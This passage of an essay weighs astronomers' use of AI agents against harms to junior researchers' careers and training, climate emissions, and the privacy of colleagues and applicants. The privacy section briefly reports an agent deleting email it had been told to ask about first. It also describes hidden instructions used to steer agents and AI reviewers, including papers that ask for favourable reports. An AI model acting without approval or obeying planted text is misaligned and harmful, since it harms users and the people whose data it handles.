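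The best evidence on career plans comes from mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published in October 2026 by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT, draws on answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly American. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) reports that about 70% of them said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while about 9% said they had become more likely to stay.

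Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of respondents expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get and 6.9% expected the opposite. Although 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, only about 8% had already decided to.

Respondents also described worse training. Some students took a problem to their supervisor and were told to ask the AI. Professors sent other students AI-written proofs to check. More than half of respondents said they would rather leave than spend their careers digesting and explaining proofs found by machines, a role some senior mathematicians have proposed for them.

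About 55% of respondents disliked using AI in their research and 31% liked it, yet 凤凰网 reports that more than 60% of those who used it bought their own subscriptions. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month. 凤凰网 attributes this spending mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. That is what we would expect if the necessity argument were right, but people may also pay for a tool they dislike because they find it useful.

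The survey was voluntary and began as a questionnaire for a letter to one department about the problems AI was causing, so worried people were probably more likely to answer. The question about staying in mathematics recorded only whether the probability had changed and in which direction, so a drop from 80% to 79% counts the same as a drop from 80% to 20%. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the mood may well be worse now.

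That question did not mention AI either, and the same young people face the funding cuts. In March 2025, before agents were common, economists surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in American biomedical laboratories about their current plans and their plans six months earlier. The AAU, an association of research universities, reports that their career intentions had already shifted after the new administration's actions. Political changes can evidently discourage young scientists even when AI is not a factor. Still, the mathematicians blamed AI directly in their other answers, and astronomers, whose work is largely mathematics and data analysis, probably feel much the same.

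### Learning by being confused

Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. In his essay *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), the Berkeley cosmologist Minas Karamanis imagines how this could happen to one of two doctoral students, Alice and Bob, who each spend a year on a similar astrophysics project. Alice reads the papers with a pencil, writes her own code and gets stuck. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the text. Each publishes one respectable paper, so a publication count would not distinguish them. But Alice has learned to sense when something is wrong with a graph, while Bob is still a beginner without his agent.

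On this view, the hours Alice spent confused were her training. Karamanis cites Schwartz's experiment as evidence. Schwartz caught Claude's invented results because he had done similar calculations by hand for decades, and Bob would have missed them. Karamanis uses agents himself and doesn't object when colleagues who learned the work first do the same, but he worries about people who use agents instead of learning it.

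Karamanis assumes in his story that Bob learns nothing, but most real students will do some of the work and delegate the rest. Some confusion is also wasted time. An afternoon spent installing old software probably teaches less about galaxies than one spent working out why a measurement came out twice as large as it should have. Karamanis answers that nobody can tell in advance which afternoon will matter. That is a good reason not to delegate everything, but a supervisor can often make a reasonable guess.

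Experiments partly support both sides. Trotta cites one study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker neural connectivity and did worse over time, and another in which using a model suppressed people's creative thinking. He thinks it is plausible that the same applies to scientific reasoning, but writing a short essay is very different from doing a research project.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested learning more directly in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam where nobody had AI. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did even better in practice and about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

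Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 people learn an unfamiliar software library, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it scored 67%. People who had used the AI mainly to ask for explanations did much better than those who had let it write the code.

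Both trials suggest that the harm depends on what a student asks the AI to do. This fits the advice of the MIT mathematician Etingof (2026) that beginners should keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI. However, both trials were much shorter than a doctorate, so they can't show whether Bob would catch up in his third year.

Better models might make Bob's ignorance matter less, an argument Karamanis has heard since 2023. He replies that somebody will always need to know what the answer should look like. The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, is a difficult case for him. The number theorist Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in about 17 million lines of code, and a computer confirmed every line before mathematicians had understood the argument. The proof did not need an expert with good instincts to catch its errors. But people still need training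 to work out why it is true, and astronomers have no program that can confirm that a planet caused a dip in a star's light.

### Who might gain

Some junior researchers have good reason to welcome agents. People in Cecilia Garraffo's office suggested to Sokol that a student who spends less time on software can spend more time studying the universe. An agent can also help a person whose university teaches little programming. For years, Kipping's viewers have sent him ideas they lacked the skills to pursue, and some of those viewers could now try their ideas without him.

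Fluency in English is the clearest example of an advantage that language models reduce. In a study by Kusumegi and colleagues, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had larger gains in output from language models. Even if the number of jobs stays the same, hiring is fairer when a good scientist no longer loses jobs because of her prose. Karamanis recalls that a successful colleague, who now champions agents for his own research, opposed language models because he would lose his advantage if everyone could write as fluently as he did.

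Writing a paper does not guarantee that anyone will read it, though. At the American Astronomical Society's journals, which Ethan Vishniac edits, every submitter used to get a personal reply. Some of the correspondence is now so strange that he suspects he is writing to agents. If editors respond by trusting only names they know, newcomers will lose much of what they gained. Price is another obstacle, since a postdoc cannot spend hundreds of dollars a month as easily as a professor can. OpenAI said in November that it would give up to 200,000 researchers free access, which would help while it lasts.

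These gains are also a poor substitute for a doctoral place. A talented student abroad may now write excellent English and run her own analysis, but she still needs a visa, a salary and someone to teach her what is worth analysing.

### Whether competitiveness answers the concern

Competition is a good reason to teach students to use agents. They will be applying for jobs against people who use them, and a supervisor who forbids the tools may damage their prospects. But competition doesn't justify having fewer students, or letting them skip the work that would teach them to judge what an agent produces.

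In other respects, competition is part of the cause. Karamanis thinks Bob is behaving rationally, because three papers will help him more than one when he applies for his first postdoc. A mentor of students and postdocs, writing for the IMS, a society of statisticians, says the temptation has grown quickly. In May 2026 a new model could produce a sophisticated mathematical paper in days, and by July its successor needed hours or minutes.

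Departments face a similar temptation. They need papers now to justify their funding, but other employers get much of the benefit of training students, since most will leave academia within a few years of finishing. Part of the professor's advantage may even come from harming his students, if he gives agents work that the students would have learned from.

*Mathematics of the Future*, by Etingof and Gerovitch of MIT (2026), proposes that committees rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, and stop treating papers alone as decisive. Half an hour of questions would probably distinguish Alice from Bob. A department could make this change without waiting for its rivals, and would benefit by hiring better people. But it would have to spend more time on each candidate, and Alice would still need to reach the shortlist, which committees often draw up by counting papers.

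## Climate impact and privacy

The professor in Princeton said the advantage of AI agents was too great for climate or privacy to matter, which is also what he said about jobs. An astronomer's heavy use of agents probably adds about 1% to the emissions their work already causes, and the whole world shares the damage. But the loss of privacy falls partly on particular people, such as the professor's students and applicants, who never agreed to it.

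### Energy per prompt and per session

Estimates of the energy used by an ordinary chatbot question now agree fairly well. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use and arrived at 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) for a short answer. Google measured 0.24 Wh for a typical question to Gemini, and *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study in *Joule*, gives a median of 0.31 Wh. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model and gives about 0.6 Wh, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

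An agent uses far more energy than a chatbot because it calls the model many times for each request, and each call includes what the agent has read so far. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he reports that 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls and used about 170 kilowatt-hours. This is about 150 watt-hours per prompt, 600 times as much as a typical chatbot question uses. His median session used about 600 watt-hours. The model wrote only 0.4% of the tokens (the fragments of text it processes), while about 96% were earlier material it was rereading.

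Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy this re-reading takes. Hausfather assumed that a re-read token needs a tenth of the energy of a new one, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price. Other assumptions gave him estimates from 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. Bahi took his figure of 150 Wh for an agent task from Hausfather, so it doesn't independently confirm Hausfather's estimate.

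*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimates of an AI agent's energy use depend heavily on the method. The paper examines one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks, which came to nearly a billion tokens. An estimator that counts only the model's output gave about 10 kWh for the whole period, while the paper's own method, which also counts re-reading, gave about 250 kWh. Nobody has checked either method against a meter on sessions this long, and the higher figure is probably towards the top of the plausible range.

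### One heavy user's year

The table below assumes that an astronomer uses agents as much as Hausfather does, about 20 prompts a day all year, and that the data centre runs on average American electricity, which emits 0.341 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh. The first three columns use Hausfather's range. The last applies Vartziotis and colleagues' central estimate, about 250 Wh per million tokens, to the 2.8 million tokens that Hausfather's average prompt consumed.

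| | Low | Central | High | Vartziotis and colleagues' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per prompt (Wh) | 60 | 150 | 290 | 700 |
| Prompts a year | 7,300 | 7,300 | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| Electricity a year (kWh) | 438 | 1,095 | 2,117 | 5,110 |
| Emissions a year (kg) | 149 | 373 | 722 | 1,743 |

The central result, which excludes the energy used to develop the models, is about half of Hausfather's figure for a return flight between San Francisco and New York. If development roughly doubles the total, as Ostrovsky's figure for chatbots suggests, the result rises to about 750 kg. Largely clean electricity would cut emissions by about 90%, but users cannot choose it, and Anthropic does not disclose where its data centres are.

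Users can reduce the energy their agents consume. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a fresh session for every task would have cut their engineer's energy use by up to about 60%, though the agent can then lose information it needs. Hausfather sends simple tasks to smaller models, which use perhaps a fifth to a seventh of the energy per token. The professor could probably have done both and kept most of his advantage.

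### What astronomers already emit

Stevens and Bellstedt (2019), in *The imperative to reduce carbon emissions in astronomy*, estimate the carbon footprint of each Australian astronomer at 37 tonnes or more a year. *Estimate of the carbon footprint of astronomical research infrastructures* (2022) breaks this down into 22 tonnes for supercomputing, 6 for flights, 5 for observatories in Australia and 4 for offices. Two of the main computing centres have since switched to renewable power, which cut the supercomputing figure to about 7 tonnes, according to *Driving action on the climate crisis through Astronomers for Planet Earth* (2023).

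The most complete estimate comes from a large institute in Toulouse. *The carbon footprint of astronomical observatories* (Knödlseder, 2024) gives about 28 tonnes per employee, including a share of the footprint of the telescopes and spacecraft whose data the institute uses.

| Source of emissions | Tonnes a year per person |
|---|---|
| Heavy use of agents, central estimate | 0.4 |
| Heavy use of agents, highest estimate above | 1.7 |
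| Flights, Australia | 6 |
| Supercomputing, Australia, after the switch to renewables | 7 |
| Observatories and spacecraft, Toulouse | 15.6 |
| All sources, Toulouse | 28 |

Agents would add 1.3% to the Toulouse total on the central estimate and about 6% on the highest. The comparison with observatories makes agents look slightly better than they should, because a space telescope emits no more when one extra astronomer uses its data. Travel is a fairer comparison, since a person can decide not to fly. Dutch astronomers' travel emits about 2 tonnes per employee, not much more than the highest estimate for agents.

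If all of the world's roughly 30,000 astronomers with doctorates used agents as heavily as Hausfather, this use would emit about 11,000 tonnes a year. By comparison, travel to 362 astronomy meetings in 2019 emitted 42,500 tonnes, according to *Astronomy's climate emissions* (2024). Knödlseder (2025) reports in *Environmental impacts of astronomical research infrastructures* that observatories and space missions emitted 1.3 million tonnes in 2022.

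These figures cover only the agent's own computing. An agent can also launch simulations on a supercomputer. If an Australian astronomer ran twice as many simulations because an agent made it easy, the extra runs would add about 7 tonnes of emissions, nearly twenty times the agent's own. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

David Hogg mentions the environment only in a footnote to his paper on why people do astrophysics. He calls the figures for language models "staggering", then adds that astrophysics as people now practise it is also very damaging. The comparison is fair, but it is a poor reason to emit more. Knödlseder calculates that astronomy needs to cut its emissions by about 7% a year to help meet the Paris climate targets. In Toulouse that means a cut of about 2 tonnes per person in the first year, and heavy use of agents would cancel nearly a fifth of it. He thinks cuts on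 that scale require less competition between countries and between scientists, and he wants the field to value slow science over citation counts. In his view, the competition that pushes astronomers towards agents is also part of the climate problem.

### Data centres

A critic could object that one person's use is the wrong thing to measure, because companies build data centres to meet the demand they expect from everybody. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, largely on building more data centres. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' electricity consumption will rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, which would be about 3%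 of the world's electricity. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts 2,354 TWh by 2035.

Much of the new power comes from fossil fuels. The 400 largest American data centres emitted more than 25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the year to April 2025, more than Denmark did, according to a Harvard study described in PBS News' *Study reveals energy demands and emissions of America's data centers* (2026). The IEA expects data centres' emissions worldwide to rise by 70% by 2030 (Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* (2026)). Some of the harm is local. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after the company xAI installed gas turbines for a nearby data centre.

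Energy use has kept growing despite better technology. Google cut the energy used by a typical Gemini question by a factor of 33 in a year, but people use more computing as it becomes more efficient, and agents could speed up this growth. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, the agents would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres in 2026.

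The objection is right that the total harm is serious and that people outside astronomy bear nearly all of it, but astronomers cause only a small part of it. Even if all 30,000 of them were heavy users, they would consume about 33 gigawatt-hours a year, or one part in 15,000 of what data centres used in 2025. Whether such a small share gives anyone a moral reason to abstain is a separate question. Universities have more influence than individuals because a university that buys licences for thousands of people could ask the seller where its models run and how much energy they use.

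### What an agent can see

An agent with access to the professor's email, files, servers and calendar could read confidential material from other people, such as a student's explanation of why she missed an exam, a report on a colleague's paper or a rival group's unpublished proposal. The calendar might show who is interviewing for a job. A research server often holds collaborators' data, and sometimes the passwords to other machines.

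The agent may not read all of this, but whatever it does read usually leaves the professor's computer, because the model runs on the company's servers. Vartziotis and colleagues explain that Claude Code sends the conversation again each time the agent uses a tool, so a letter that the agent opens in the morning may go to the company dozens of times by the afternoon.

How the company may then use the letter depends on the type of account. When the professor spoke, in January 2026, Anthropic let people with personal accounts choose whether it could train new models on their chats and coding sessions. It kept the data of those who agreed for up to five years. When anyone else deleted a conversation, Anthropic normally deleted its copy within 30 days. OpenAI trained on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. Neither company trained on data from business or university accounts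 by default.

The professor paid for his subscriptions himself, according to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, so he may well have been using personal accounts. If so, one setting could have determined whether his colleagues' letters became training data. He would have learned about that setting by reading the terms, but he said he did not care about them.

A court can also override a company's normal practice. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. The order covered personal accounts but exempted the business and university versions of ChatGPT.

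An agent that can act on what it reads creates further risks. In February 2026 an AI safety researcher at Meta reported that an agent had begun deleting her email although she had told it to ask first. An outsider can also exploit an agent by sending it a message with hidden instructions, for example to forward certain files. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but nobody has found a way to make them do so every time.

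### Other people's secrets

The professor who said the loss of privacy was irrelevant may have been right about his own privacy. An adult can decide that having a good assistant matters more to him than keeping his diary private. But a colleague who wrote a frank letter about a job candidate was relying on the professor to keep it confidential, and he is still obliged to do so even if he does not care about his own privacy.

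Two US research funders already restrict the use of AI in peer review. In June 2023 the National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. That December the National Science Foundation barred reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to an AI tool it had not approved. Proposals contain unpublished ideas, and applicants could lose credit for theirs if a proposal leaked. Sokol reports that some astronomers let agents read their peers' telescope proposals, which exposes those peers to the same risk.

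A reviewer who gives an agent access to a whole mailbox can easily break rules against uploading proposals by accident. For example, the reviewer may ask the agent to summarise the week's unread messages when one of them has a proposal attached.

### Screening graduate applicants

The professor also used AI to help screen applicants for graduate study, presumably for a university, since the Institute awards no degrees. According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, the AI did not make the decisions. He called the result the best of his career, "faster, more accurate, more reliable".

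He could judge the speed but hardly the accuracy, because it takes years to find out whether a student becomes a good scientist, and a department seldom learns what the people it rejected would have done there. The applicants may have gained something, since a tired professor with 300 files also makes mistakes. But a typical file contains grades, a personal statement and three confidential letters, and sometimes an account of an illness or a family crisis. Nothing in the retelling suggests that he asked the applicants or their referees for permission, and few applicants would feel free to refuse.

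American law gives these applicants little protection. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what universities may disclose from students' records, but it does not cover people who apply and never attend. A university may share enrolled students' records with an outside company that does work for it, as long as the university directly controls how the company uses them. A professor's personal subscription is unlikely to meet that condition. The Act could therefore prohibit a professor from uploading a current student's file but allow the same upload of a rejected applicant's file.

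European data protection law covers applicants. A university needs a legal basis for using their data, must tell them how it uses the data, and must have a contract with any company that processes the data on its behalf. With some exceptions, applicants also have the right not to have important decisions about them made by a machine alone.

A professor may not satisfy that last rule just by treating an AI's ranking as advice. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about credit scores, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A professor who read only the top 30 of 300 ranked files would find it hard to show that he had rejected the other 270 himself. These rules can also apply to an American university if it recruits students in Europe.

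The EU's AI Act goes further and treats AI systems meant to determine university admission as high-risk. It exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, unless they profile people, as a system that scores applicants' ability probably would. A university using a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell applicants about it.

None of these duties applied at the time of the meeting. They were due to begin in August 2026, and the European Commission had already proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Even once they apply, they will not normally cover an American department that admits students to an American campus. The professor may therefore not have broken any law, but his applicants still bore a risk while he got most of the benefit.

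Applicants might also learn to exploit the system. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found research papers with hidden text instructing AI reviewers to give a favourable report. An applicant could hide a similar line in a personal statement, and a professor who read only the AI's summary would not see it.

### Safer ways to use agents

Much of the danger was avoidable and comes from how the professor set up his agents. A university can sign a contract that forbids the company to train on the university's data, limits how long the company keeps the data, and gives the university some control over their use. Such a contract addresses most of the worry about training and storage, and makes it much easier to comply with student-records and data-protection laws. It does not lift a funder's ban, because the funder also has to approve the tool.

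Models that run on a university's own computers offer stronger protection. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a department can use one to read applications without sending them to an AI company. An agent built on such a model can still delete a file or obey a hidden instruction, and it can leak data if it has internet access. The remedy is to limit its permissions. An agent fixing a simulation needs access to the code folder but not to the professor's inbox.

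These precautions limit what agents can do. The best open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker than the best commercial ones, and an agent needs access to the inbox to answer email. But the professor weighed all the benefits of using agents against all the loss of privacy, as if he had to accept both or neither. With a university contract, he could have used much the same commercial models, and he could have read the applications himself or used a local model for them. He only needed to weigh his applicants' privacy against the extra time and trouble of doing so.

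## Whether competition justifies setting the concerns aside

The professor could have kept his applicants' files private without giving up much, so competition did not force him to dismiss that concern. To set aside harms that are harder to avoid, he would need to show that the gain outweighs them, that abstaining would change nothing, or that the pressure on him excuses his choice.

### Whether the gain outweighs the harm

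The professor's gains over his rivals are their losses, so the main benefit left when everyone is counted is the knowledge gained. The best case for adoption is therefore based on that knowledge and leaves out competition.

The case for setting the concerns aside is serious. A discovery about the universe can last for centuries and doesn't run out as more people learn it. Taxpayers fund much of astronomy, and David Hogg himself thinks astronomers owe it to them to measure things as efficiently as possible, unless a slower method has some intellectual value. He admits that this conflicts slightly with his view that students are not labour to deploy efficiently.

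Some of the work that agents could take over is also dull. Sokol asked Cecilia Garraffo about a photographic plate from 1934 on which Muriel Mussells Seyfert, one of Harvard's human "computers", had marked 431 galaxies by hand. Seyfert's uncredited work helped to estimate the mass of a galaxy cluster, and the result supported an early proposal that the cluster contained dark matter. Sokol wondered what it would mean if people like Seyfert no longer made such discoveries. Garraffo answered that the work had clearly been tedious, and that she found a truth like general relativity more romantic than the moment of human insight. She said that covering up the truth so that people can feel they discovered it was "very narcissistic, in a way".

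That is a fair criticism of anyone who would refuse to look at a correct answer because a machine had found it. It is less fair to someone who would adopt agents more slowly. Much of what agents find, people would find later anyway, and most galaxies will look the same in ten years. Delay matters more for a supernova, which fades, and for problems people would never have solved unaided.

Hogg gives another reason to think that going slower does little harm. A delay in cancer research can lead to deaths, but nothing people do depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. Some colleagues object that astronomy has given other fields better detectors, cameras and spacecraft. He agrees and adds that the same technology helps armed forces aim weapons, but he argues that astronomers build these tools to do astronomy, and that no practical work depends on what they find with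 them.

That reply goes slightly too far, because a better camera for observing the oceans is a benefit whatever its designers intended. But such benefits come mainly from building instruments, so an agent that writes a paper in a day instead of three months adds few of them. Hogg makes one exception for the search for asteroids that could hit the Earth, where speed might matter a great deal.

Haste is also riskier in astrophysics because the field lacks practical uses. If biologists misunderstand a protein, a drug based on their work will fail and expose the mistake. Astrophysics has no such test, and Hogg warns that a wrong result can therefore survive and mislead later work.

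Hogg thinks people are the purpose of the research, but he allows that the field's greatest long-term achievements, such as the theory of gravity, may matter as much as people do. He thinks a single doctoral project matters far less than the student doing it.

Hogg argues that astronomers want to do the work themselves. Anyone who can get a doctorate in astrophysics, he says, could earn far more elsewhere and pay several astrophysicists to find the answers faster. Jim Simons did something similar by running a hedge fund and funding research with the profits. Since most astrophysicists don't do this, Hogg concludes that they must want more than the answers.

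Few astrophysicists could run a successful hedge fund, though, and a person can want both to know something and to discover it themselves. Taxpayers may also care about the answers even if astronomers mainly enjoy the search. Still, some funders do care about the people doing the research. According to Hogg, Germany's Max Planck Society supports astrophysics because it trains a technical workforce.

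Rafael Martínez-Galarza shares Garraffo's wish to understand the universe, but he sees science as a social activity, done by and for humans. He told Sokol that he saw no point in rushing to understand the universe "if that means a step back in the human experience". His view is compatible with much of hers. Faster discovery is a good enough reason to use an agent that counts galaxies and spares somebody a month of tedious work, but it is a poor reason to train fewer people, at least in a field where so little depends on speed.

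### Whether one more adopter makes a difference

Climate change looks easier to set aside, because no single astronomer can do much about it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, gives the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would take it otherwise. Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he accepts that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference. But he thinks people often believe their acts make no difference when they do.

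Glover calls one mistake a size illusion. A donation will not end a famine, but it may save a person's life, which is a significant difference to that person. Another mistake is to count a very small harm as zero. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a lunch of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager would notice what any single bandit took, yet all the lunches are gone. Glover divides the total harm among the bandits, so each is responsible for 100 beans, or one lunch.

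This method gives a small but definite harm for one more heavy user of AI agents. On the central estimate, such a user adds about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne at about $190, so the user causes roughly $75 of damage a year. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (2025), the philosopher de Fine Licht calls even a whole university's contribution to climate change "effectively zero". He considers and rejects the objection that small harms add up. But the contribution looks like zero mainly because he compares it with the whole of climate change, which is close to Glover's size illusion.

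Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a thousand torturers who each have a victim wired to a machine. At first, each torturer turns his own victim's switch a thousand times. Later, each presses a button that turns the switch on all thousand machines once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and argues that each acts as wrongly as before, because he knowingly joins others in causing great suffering.

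Like the torturers in Parfit's example, heavy users of AI know that many others are doing the same thing and that together they cause harm, in this case by adding to global warming. The example is therefore a reason to count the harm, however thinly it is spread. But it doesn't show that using AI is wrong, because an astronomer who uses it may achieve something worthwhile, and the torturers don't.

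Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, reaches a similar result by looking only at what each person does. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the day's total has one chance in 25 of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken he sold. AI companies probably add computers in batches too. If a company added a batch for every 1,000 heavy users, a new user would have about one chance in 1,000 of causing 400 tonnes of emissions a year, so the expected amount would again be 0.4 tonnes a year.

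Kagan also argues that a case like the Harmless Torturers is impossible. Suppose someone asked a victim after every turn of the switch whether he was in pain. If he could never tell one step from the next, he would keep answering no even when he was in agony. But his answer must change at some step, so each turn has some chance of making a noticeable difference.

If *n* people act in the same way and together cause harm *B* and good *g*, the expected value of one person's act is (*g* − *B*)/*n*, which is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total good. For AI agents, then, the question is still whether the good outweighs the harm. If Kagan is right, adopters cannot settle it by pointing out that each of them is only one among many.

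Kagan allows an exception for someone who knows that an act will change nothing, such as a customer who has learned that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. Critics also object that real supply chains are more complicated than his example. Alastair Norcross, who gives a similar answer to Kagan's, argues that these objections fail. The objection is partly convincing for data centres, because companies build them on forecasts that one subscription may never affect. It is much less convincing for the electricity that prompts use, since a busy chip draws more power than an idle one.

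Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) offers the professor more support in *It's Not My Fault*. He considers someone who drives a petrol-hungry car just for fun and finds no defensible moral principle that obliges people to cut their own emissions. Mark Budolfson argues that nobody has to do something they know to be burdensome and futile. Bowman (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the electricity use of generative models in the blog post *Against Vibes Part 2*, partly because the harm depends on how clean the electricity is.

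But Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it may be morally better not to take the drive, and that people who take it regularly should perhaps feel ashamed, according to College of Charleston's *It's Not My Fault*, an outline of his paper. Other philosophers defend an individual duty. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, derives one from the responsibility emitters share as a group.

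The argument that one person makes no difference is therefore strongest for the climate, though doubtful even there. It is weaker for jobs, because when a professor gives up a student place, a particular person loses it, unless the department immediately gives the place to another professor.

The argument from competition is weakest for privacy. A professor who gives an agent a confidential letter breaks a promise to the person who wrote it, even though millions of other users do the same with their own mail. He might answer that another member of the admissions committee had already uploaded the same letter. In an example from Parfit that fits this reply, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, given the other, but both people acted wrongly because together they killed him.

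The argument can also work against adoption. If rivals with agents would have made the same discovery a month later, the professor's agent gives the world that knowledge only a month sooner. If he counts none of the harm because others would have caused it anyway, he can't count the whole discovery as his contribution.

His influence on other people matters too. Glover describes "spirals", in which a small act sets off larger effects, as when a party that loses a few voters looks hopeless to the rest. De Fine Licht considers a similar effect among universities, in which a university that allows AI freely may lead others to do the same to stay competitive. A professor who urges thirty colleagues to adopt agents may cause far more use than his own. If three of them become heavy users because of him, he has quadrupled his effect on emissions.

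### When pressure is an excuse

A driver who helps robbers escape because they have threatened to kill his family has a strong excuse. English and American criminal law generally accept this excuse only for threats of death or serious injury, so the threat of losing a job would not count. A smaller threat can still lessen moral blame a little. How much depends on what the person stood to lose, how much harm the act did, and whether they had a reasonable alternative.

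A postdoc looking for a permanent job has more to lose than a tenured professor, sometimes including her visa. She also has no say in how hiring committees judge candidates, so she did not create the competition and can do little to change it.

The professor's best defence is that grants pay for students and postdocs, so other people could lose their jobs if he loses a grant. This pressure is real, but it is also a reason to care about jobs, which he said he didn't care about. He probably also helps decide what counts as a good application, and he increases the pressure on everyone else by promoting agents.

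Even the postdoc can cite competition as an excuse only for what she must do to keep up. She may need an agent to write code as fast as her rivals do, but the job market doesn't require her to give it a colleague's unpublished proposal.

An appeal to competitive pressure is also hard to reconcile with "I don't care", because people who act under pressure usually wish they did not have to. The professor may not have meant to offer an excuse.

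### What adopters still owe

Even if adopting agents is permissible, an adopter still has a duty to limit the harm where doing so requires little sacrifice, for example by leaving students the tasks they would learn from. Glover points out that a person who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder. Similarly, an astronomer who uses an agent to submit twice as many papers, but reviews no more than before, leaves more reviewing to his colleagues.

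Researchers who use AI agents also have a duty to tell their readers. Hogg argues that authors have to take responsibility for their work, which a language model cannot do. Because a model's answers are hard to reproduce, he suggests that astronomers might have to record and publish every exchange with it, though he concedes that this is a lot to ask. Competition discourages disclosure because admitting to AI use may count against an author. But an author who keeps quiet for that reason gains only by misleading the people who judge the work.

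Competition is a much weaker reason to oppose a rule that binds everyone, because rivals must obey it too. Parfit describes a conditional agreement in which each person promises to cooperate only if everyone else promises the same. Large groups rarely reach such an agreement, but he thinks they may not need a formal one if most people dislike taking advantage of others and feel sure that enough people will cooperate.

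Even philosophers who doubt that individuals must cut their own emissions may accept a duty to promote collective action. *Changing Society or Changing One's Behavior*, a thesis from Leiden University, reports Sinnott-Armstrong's suggestion that individuals have this duty as citizens. De Fine Licht thinks universities could together press AI companies to treat workers better and reduce environmental damage, because the companies value them as customers and as a source of recruits. A senior professor can push for this much more effectively than a postdoc.

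Astronomers who would prefer that everyone use agents without limits can oppose such rules without contradicting themselves. But they would have to defend that preference on its merits to the students, applicants and others who bear the harm, rather than cite competition as the reason for it.

The professor was at least open with his colleagues about how much he used agents. But the retelling includes nothing he did to reduce the harms he acknowledged, and no rule he would support. Acknowledging the harms does not reduce them, tell applicants what happened to their files, or help bring in a rule.

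## What the meeting shows about pressure on elite researchers

The professor recommended AI agents to his colleagues at an institute meant to shelter scholars from outside pressure. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Mission & History*, its first director, Abraham Flexner, wanted scholars to have "complete intellectual liberty" and no administrative duties. The permanent professors hold their posts for life, have no classes to teach and choose their own research. They have less need to stay competitive than almost any other scientists, so it is odd that an argument about competitiveness came from the Institute.

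The account is odd partly because Kipping, in retelling it, supplied most of the talk of rivals. The professor may also work mainly at a university. But he spoke as though the case for AI agents were settled, which is strange for someone whose job presumably does not depend on using them.

### What a permanent post protects

The Institute charges no tuition and depends little on government money. In 2020–21 its endowment covered 53% of a $64 million budget, private donors 31% and government agencies 10%, according to an Institute booklet. This funding only partly protects its researchers from pressure. The Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists NASA and the National Science Foundation among the funders of some programmes, and its astrophysicists must apply for time on the Webb telescope like researchers elsewhere.

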